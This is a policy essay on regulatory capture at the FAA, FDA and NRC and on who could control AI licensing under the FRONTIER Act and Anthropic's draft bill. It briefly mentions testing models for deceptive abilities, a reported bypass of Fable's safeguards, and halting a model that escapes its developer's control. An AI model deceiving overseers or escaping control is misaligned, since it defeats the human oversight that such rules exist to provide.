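
Almost any decision that pleases a company can look like capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. The accuser must first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. A single bad decision does not meet their definition, which requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

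Intent and cause are the hardest parts of regulatory capture to prove, because an agency can also favor an industry because it is underfunded, mistaken or deceived. The distinction matters because more money would help an underfunded agency but might only make a captured one more effective at serving the industry.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. They add that industries often want weaker rules rather than barriers against competitors. The airline board was probably a case of strong capture by the end. In the best-known recent failures of the FAA, the FDA and the NRC, critics complain that the agency checked too little.

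### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA delegates part of its checking to company employees or private bodies. Boeing engineers review test results and drawings and sign findings on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually. A 2005 rule let it authorise a company to run the work, and it authorised Boeing in 2009. Boeing then chose the engineers, who answered to Boeing managers, while the FAA supervised the group as a whole.

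When the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them, or one overseer for every 33 employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

The case for delegation is serious. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than most officials could, and flying became very safe while the FAA relied on people like them. But an engineer who finds a fault has to raise it with the company that decides whether to promote him. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which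 39% of respondents with delegated powers had noticed possible undue pressure.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The MAX's large engines tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first design needed signals from two kinds of sensor and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees and could repeat the movement. It relied on a single angle sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down again and again.

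The inspector general found that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the MAX's MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. According to the House committee, minutes from 2013 record Boeing staff worrying that presenting MCAS as a new function might require more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. Several employees in that role also knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, with results he called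 catastrophic. They didn't pass the warning on to the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

Deception explains less of what happened after the first crash, which killed 189 people in October 2018. That December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash, in March 2019, killed another 157 people.

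The concealment alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. Other evidence comes closer to meeting the test. The House committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted the rudder cables better protected in case an engine broke apart. The industry had also lobbied for a 2018 law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work, and President Trump signed it about three weeks before the first crash. Together these events suggest a repeated and intended shift towards Boeing's interests. It was weak capture, since few people would claim that passengers would be safer with no certification.

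### The 2020 reform and Boeing's returned powers

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and managers may not pressure those employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's command. The agency must also review new safety-critical features itself before delegating the main findings about them.

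The FAA had separately stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final permission for each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA's direct checks did not prevent every defect. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, even though the FAA itself had issued that aircraft's certificate.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing issue some MAX and 787 certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would give its inspectors more time to watch production. That is a reasonable trade if the inspectors do go to the assembly line, where they could still spot defects such as missing bolts.

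### Aducanumab

The FDA can become too close to an applicant even though no company employee signs approvals on its behalf. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis predicted failure. Later data from one trial indicated that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly, while the other trial found no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

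The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. It used accelerated approval, on the grounds that aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. Officials had said at the meeting that they were not relying on amyloid in that way, so the advisers never voted on the argument the agency used to approve the drug.

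Two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The agency and the company had also jointly prepared the advisers' briefing document, and the FDA's own statistician had disagreed with its favourable conclusion. This is good evidence that the two worked closely together, but weaker evidence that Biogen had captured the agency. Patients' groups were also pressing for approval. The theory behind the approval had some basis too, since lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, later slowed decline by 27% in a successful trial.

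### Davis-Besse and the resident inspectors

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to check the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor, but the agency settled for a shutdown in mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel, leaving a steel lining roughly a third of an inch thick to hold back water at about 150 times normal air pressure.

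The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, a finding the agency's chairman disputed. The company later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. As with the MAX, the regulator relied on an account from a company that would lose money by telling the truth.

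The NRC also had its own people at the plant. Since the late 1970s it has stationed resident inspectors, normally at least two, at every operating nuclear power station. They work there every day, enter most areas without an escort, read the operators' logs and watch tests, but they do not decide on licences. The NRC pays them and reassigns them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

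An agency review found that the inspectors at Davis-Besse knew boric acid and rust had been clogging filters inside the containment building but did not pursue the cause. They had the access that FAA officials lacked with the MAX, but failed to recognise what the evidence meant.

### What has limited capture

Foreign regulators were the quickest check on the FAA. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the European Union followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. European officials then did their own review and let the aircraft return two months later than the FAA did. But they had accepted much of the FAA's original work on the MAX, so having a second regulator did not help until it checked the aircraft itself. Europe's drug regulator did its own review of aducanumab, and its committee recommended refusal. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans,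 would pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents but does not certify aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. In 2025 it blamed Boeing for the missing bolts and criticised the FAA's oversight. Congress can force companies to hand over records, which is how the public learned about the 2013 MCAS meeting. But accident investigators and congressional committees usually begin their work after people have been hurt.

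Publishing the reasons for a decision can let outsiders challenge it earlier. They could criticise the aducanumab decision in detail because the FDA had released its statistician's dissent. Much less is public about the federal government's voluntary tests of AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework is confidential and that nobody has to publish the results or name the companies that took part.

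Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of a test for cyber weapons might help an attacker, but the government need not hide everything. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that under export-control rules the government has long published the thresholds that trigger a review, such as the strength of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. If AI rules worked the same way, a developer could at least tell whether officials were treating it like its rivals.

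### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give much of the checking of AI developers to independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by government. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and adds duties as developers grow.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
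| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

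The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the verifier decides whether the framework is adequate. The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The verifier, a private organisation hired by the developer, would therefore make a judgement that tests alone cannot settle.

The bill would license verifiers but not models, so a developer would not need a verifier's approval before release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

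Some of the bill's rules would protect a verifier's independence. The verifier would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and describe any limits on its access. The government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, wants competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

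The bill weakens that accountability by shielding verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Losing the licence would therefore be the main penalty, and officials may hesitate to impose it if there are few other verifiers. The conservative opinion newsletter amuse warns that a shortage of assessors could create long queues and so limit who can compete. Only very large developers would have to queue. The bill also requires GAO to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

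The developer would still choose its verifier. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that a panel of experts convened by California's governor suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers.

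An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the panel's suggestion. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often recorded emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk.

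The FRONTIER Act could stop California from trying this with frontier developers, because it bars states from imposing new auditing duties of this kind. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue developers for violations. But the country would lose the chance to have a second regulator with different rules, and such a regulator was one of the more useful checks on the FAA.

### An industry-funded body

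FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes his plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, but developers would later have to go through the industry-funded body before deploying a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

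The council's experts compare industry funding with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate mortgage securities, and many of the top-rated ones later failed. The comparison fits the FRONTIER Act better than FINRA, because a brokerage firm cannot choose a more lenient alternative to FINRA, whereas a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency.

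A single body has a different weakness, because the industry needs to influence only one board. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber those from the industry, yet the council's experts report concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest gradually change the board's priorities. They propose paying for the writing of safety standards only with non-industry money, and spending the industry's money on shared testing tools. That addresses the funding, but the body would still depend on expertise that, they acknowledge, has increasingly moved into private companies.

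### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November that names no author, would use federal employees instead. Teams of examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review each model's safeguards during development. The proposal cites the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants as its precedent. The examiners would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. Federal agencies would also have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards with the safeguards needed at each level. The framework does not specify whether an examiner could block a release.

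Government-paid examiners would avoid the conflict of interest that Boeing's delegated engineers face, but they could still grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside. In 2009 an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors often deferred to the banks they oversaw. An AI regulator could easily copy the NRC's limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant, but with only a handful of frontier developers, it would have few places to move examiners to.

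Some developers have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and in November the company named four organisations that would supply embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors would see some internal models and training processes. But Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

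OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can question an operator directly. The MCAS minutes show why internal messages matter, because Boeing's formal submissions did not reveal what its staff had decided to play down.

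Federal examiners would also need an agency with enough people to interpret what they found. The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The NRC spends almost 80 times the centre's budget on salaries and overheads. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An agency in that condition would have to rely heavily on the developers' explanations.

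### AI companies' influence on the rules

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The interviews record what the experts believed, so they don't show that any company changed a policy.

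Companies have since become more directly involved in writing the rules. The Washington Examiner reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to amuse. Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under this bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and face a court challenge afterwards.

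Anthropic's version would be harder for officials to use against any developer, including Anthropic. A critic who calls that capture would have to explain why the public interest requires a faster power, since someone who fears that politicians will abuse an emergency order could reasonably prefer to involve a judge. The two bills also share wording, such as a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but this is poor evidence that a company wrote the House bill, because California's 2025 law already used the same figure.

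President Trump has treated AI companies' requests for regulation as suspicious in themselves. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him asking when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would have expected companies to ask for rules that help them. But his theory applies best when companies in an industry want the same rules, and AI companies disagree. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards. Legislators can at least hear each side's objections to the other's proposals, although neither side necessarily represents the public.

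People also move between policy work and the AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI, and one works for the California emergency office that receives AI incident reports. These moves do not show that the advice was biased. Few people understand frontier models, so a regulator that refused to hire former AI company employees would miss much of the expertise it needs. It could instead bar new staff from handling their former employer's cases and make departing officials wait before joining a company they had examined.

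## Who controls the licensing agency

A regulator that resists pressure from the companies it oversees can still give way to a president. How much the records of the FAA, the FDA and the NRC should reassure critics of AI licensing depends on what kept presidents from misusing those agencies and whether those checks still exist.

### The legal checks

Congress has listed the grounds on which the FDA may refuse a drug, such as inadequate safety tests, too little evidence that the drug works or unreliable manufacturing, and the maker's politics are not among them. The FDA must give its reasons and offer the company a hearing, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. People whose interests a reactor would affect can also ask the NRC for a hearing and later go to court. An FAA certificate holder can appeal a suspension to the National Transportation Safety Board and then to a court.

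Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". They consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot invent better ones afterwards. If officials wanted to refuse a drug because the president disliked its maker, they would need a scientific reason that the statute allows and that fits the trial results and the agency's treatment of similar drugs. Staff who disagreed could put their objections in writing. Officials could still abuse their power, but they would probably leave evidence.

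Courts are a weaker check on technical judgements. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predictions about new AI models would often fit that description, so it would be hard to catch an official who acted from a bad motive but gave a plausible technical reason. Companies may also hesitate to sue a regulator whose next approval they need. If they do sue, the product normally stays off the market during the case, which could use up much of an AI model's short commercial life.

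### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1956 a group of companies asked the Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to conclude that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, withheld the report and issued the construction permit.

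Labour unions challenged the permit. An appeals court set it aside in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored it a year later, ruling that the commission could wait until the operating licence to make its full safety finding. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Congress had created a more useful check in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications. The NRC now wants to narrow that committee's reviews.

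The conflict between promotion and safety at the Atomic Energy Commission became more visible in the early 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was not taking environmental law seriously in its licensing. At hearings that began the next year, some of the commission's researchers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work after a large pipe broke. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave reactor development to a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No more than three of the NRC's five commissioners could come from one party, and a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

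The split did not immediately change the regulators' habits, partly because many of the same staff moved to the new agency. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident found in 1979 that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The commission wanted stricter nuclear safety, and it recommended giving the president more control over the agency. It proposed replacing the five commissioners, whom it considered too divided to manage safety well, with one administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

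AI policy has a similar conflict of roles. The Commerce Department promotes American technology abroad and also houses the government's centre for testing AI models. WLRN reports that the FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary for AI security in the same department. A separate agency would remove the conflict within the department, although the president would still appoint the agency's head.

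### The dispute over emergency contraception

Plan B is a hormone pill that can prevent pregnancy if a woman takes it soon after sex. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999, and in 2001 medical and public health groups petitioned the agency to allow sales without a prescription. The manufacturer applied for the same change in 2003. The FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, but in May 2004 the agency refused, citing a lack of data on girls under 16.

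From 1994 to 2004, FDA advisers considered 23 applications to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale. The application for Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, was the only one the agency refused after the advisers recommended approval. Congress's audit office found that the officials who would normally have signed the refusal disagreed with it and did not sign. When the agency postponed a further decision in 2005, the head of its women's health office resigned. Two senators then held up the confirmation of a new FDA commissioner, and in August 2006 the agency allowed sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over.

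In 2009 Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, ruled that political pressure had driven the FDA's handling of the emergency contraceptive Plan B under President George W. Bush. He ordered the agency to lower the age for nonprescription sales to 17 and reconsider the remaining restrictions. In December 2011, under President Obama, the FDA's commissioner was ready to remove the age limit, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her. Korman found in April 2013 that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and without scientific justification, and he ordered the government to lift the restrictions. The government dropped its appeal in June and approved unrestricted sales of the main one-pill version, more than 12 years after the petition to sell the drug over the counter.

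The courts eventually overruled administrations of both parties. Korman could do so because the advisers' vote, the staff's objections and the FDA's treatment of other drugs were on record. But a check that takes 12 years would be nearly useless to an AI developer. In this case, the FDA's established process, which the Cato Institute says "guarantees due process", made interference easier to prove but did not prevent it.

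The politicians in both administrations were responding to a moral dispute about teenagers and sex, and neither administration seemed to be punishing the drug's maker. AI models can answer questions about sex, religion and elections, so some of the disputes about them could also be moral.

The FDA resisted political pressure more quickly in 2020. Its officials wanted companies to follow at least half of the participants in COVID-19 vaccine trials for two months after the last dose, which made authorisation before the November presidential election unlikely. When the White House held up the formal guidance, officials published the same standard in papers for their advisers, and the White House then let the guidance through. President Trump could have dismissed the commissioner at any time, so the FDA's resistance must have depended on something other than job protection, perhaps the political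 damage of appearing to rush a vaccine.

### Presidential control since 2025

In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review before publication. The order also told federal employees to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The review doesn't cover individual licences, but a president who shapes the rules can affect every later application.

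In June 2025, Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner at the NRC, without citing any of the causes that the 1974 act requires for removal. Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020, and Hanson's current term was due to run until 2029. The removal came about three weeks after the executive order that set 18-month deadlines for reactor reviews. Hanson said his removal was contrary to existing law and longstanding precedent.

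The Supreme Court changed that precedent a year later, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump had dismissed one of its Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices held that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

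The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who answers to voters, so an official whom the president cannot remove exercises public power without clear accountability. It added that protecting officials from the president often just makes them more obedient to Congress.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court treated making binding rules and deciding cases within an agency as executive power. The NRC does both, so its commissioners have probably lost their protection from removal too. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies now exposed to presidential control, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). The article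 also quotes Ari Peskoe, a Harvard energy lawyer, who cautions that the ruling did not explicitly end protection for the energy regulator he studies. On the same day, the court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, an exception that would hardly apply to a new AI agency.

The court did not decide whether a president may directly dismiss officials below the head of an agency. That could matter more for licensing than whether a president may dismiss commissioners, since reviewers and hearing judges do most of the work on an application.

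*Slaughter* weakens the argument from precedent less than one might expect, because presidents could always dismiss the heads of two of the three agencies it relies on, the FDA and the FAA. Those agencies' decisions must have stayed mostly technical for other reasons, including the statutes, the courts, the professional staff and the fear of scandal. But presidents may also have held back from using that power out of custom, which can end quickly, as Hanson's removal shows.

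Congress can still require a minimum number of members or votes before a commission acts. The NRC already needs three commissioners for a quorum, but the president's party can hold three of the five seats, so a president could remove the other two commissioners and still have a quorum. If an AI commission with the same structure needed four votes to refuse a model's release, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. The rule would have to specify four votes rather than four-fifths of sitting members, because if only three members remained, their votes would meet the four-fifths threshold. The rule would make it harder to block a model only if developers could release models unless the commission refused. If they needed approval first, a vacancy could leave the commission without enough votes to approve any model.

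### Restraining AI models without a licensing law

The government can already stop an AI model without a licensing system. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models because of export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. These dates come from The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

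The controls covered customers inside the United States because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there counts as an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public notice and court review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but unlike a drug company, it cannot challenge a decision on the grounds that it was arbitrary.

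According to the Cato Institute, officials justified the restriction with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. The claim that users could get around Fable's safeguards came from another private company, and the public learned of it from the press.

The White House reportedly also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of its next model, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Informal talks ended that restriction within weeks too. Because officials restrained a rival company as well, the June measures look less like a personal campaign against Anthropic. A real security concern may have driven them, but outsiders cannot easily tell because the government did not have to publish its reasons.

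An earlier dispute was closer to what critics of licensing fear. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech and had denied it due process.

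A judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in late March, but in April Anthropic failed to stop the label in a parallel case before an appeals court in Washington, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The California judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court struck down the blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) of 8 September. Anthropic got some protection within a month and a full ruling in about six months. This was far faster than the Plan B case, but six months is still half the commercial life of a typical frontier model.

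### Whether a statute would limit the president

In *Presidential Regulation*, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the title phrase for economic rules that a president imposes without the usual agency process, using powers that Congress gave directly to him or his own constitutional powers over foreign affairs and security. The Administrative Procedure Act does not bind the president, and judges defer to him more than to agencies. Their examples come from Biden's presidency and Trump's first term, and include Biden's rules for AI developers. Meyer and Sitaraman consider the results less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

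They also expect presidents to do more of it. Congress is deadlocked, lawyers on the left and right have embraced broad theories of presidential power, and the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. Judges are especially reluctant to question decisions about foreign affairs, so presidents have a reason to present domestic rules as security measures. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes their warning that such a president decides "which domestic constituencies to favor".

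Private access to the president can matter a great deal. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks each spoke to Trump in the hours before he postponed his AI order in May, according to press reports cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). None of them had to file a public comment. Görgen contrasts this with the FDA, which must take public comments on its rules and defend its decisions in court. He also objects to classified testing by the National Security Agency because outsiders cannot read the results.

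Ramzanali and Lenhart conclude from these events that Congress should create an expert agency with public rules. Cato's analysts draw the opposite conclusion and want a narrow statute with clear standards and limits on officials. Alan Raul, a lawyer who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, also asks for legislation in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026). All of them think written law would restrain a president better than the current arrangement does.

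Sceptics can reply that a statute would add a power without removing the existing ones. A licensing requirement would also let an official stop a model by doing nothing, whereas today the official has to act, and a court can examine the action. Congress could reduce that danger with a deadline similar to the one in the 1938 drug law, after which a developer could release its model unless the agency had refused in writing. But an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time.

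A statute would restrain the president most clearly if it were the only way to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That wording might still allow export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival. Anthropic's draft bill would bar other federal agencies from suspending models, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it would not replace export controls or other security powers. If he is right, under either bill the government could still repeat much of what it did in June.

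### The speech objection

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", the requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films in advance only under strict conditions. The censor had to decide quickly, and to stop a film it had to go to court and prove that the First Amendment did not protect it. If the same conditions applied to AI models, a regulator could not refuse a licence and wait for the developer to sue.

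The nearest precedents for software are court cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they reached a decision. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

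A frontier model fits the DVD case better than Bernstein's. Programmers read source code to learn ideas from it, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model that way. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon also concerns what the model does. Courts usually uphold laws aimed at what code does if they serve an important purpose and restrict little more speech than necessary. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that permit systems unrelated to the content of speech need not meet all the *Freedman* conditions.

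The objection is stronger when applied to a model's answers. Developers choose what a model will discuss and how, much as an editor does, and users have their own right to receive information. The Supreme Court has not decided how far these arguments extend to AI. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

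A licensing law limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control would have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, particularly if it set clear standards and provided quick court review. A law that let officials judge whether a model's answers were truthful or politically balanced would probably fail. Even under a valid statute, it would be unlawful to refuse a licence in order to punish a developer for its opinions, but the developer would have to prove the motive. These protections apply only in the United States, and many other democracies give their governments more room to regulate speech.

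### Who could halt a dangerous model

Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would both let the government stop a model in an emergency, but a judge would be involved at a different stage in each. This comparison relies on Baker Botts's description of Anthropic's draft and the summary of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
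| Who can stop the model | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Danger required | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Causes covered | Biological weapon, cyberattack or escape from the developer's control | Catastrophic risks as the bill defines them |
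| Developer's protection | The government must persuade the judge first | Fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then court review |

The House bill would also require the secretary to send every order to Congress and report twice a year on how the power is used. A company that disobeyed could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

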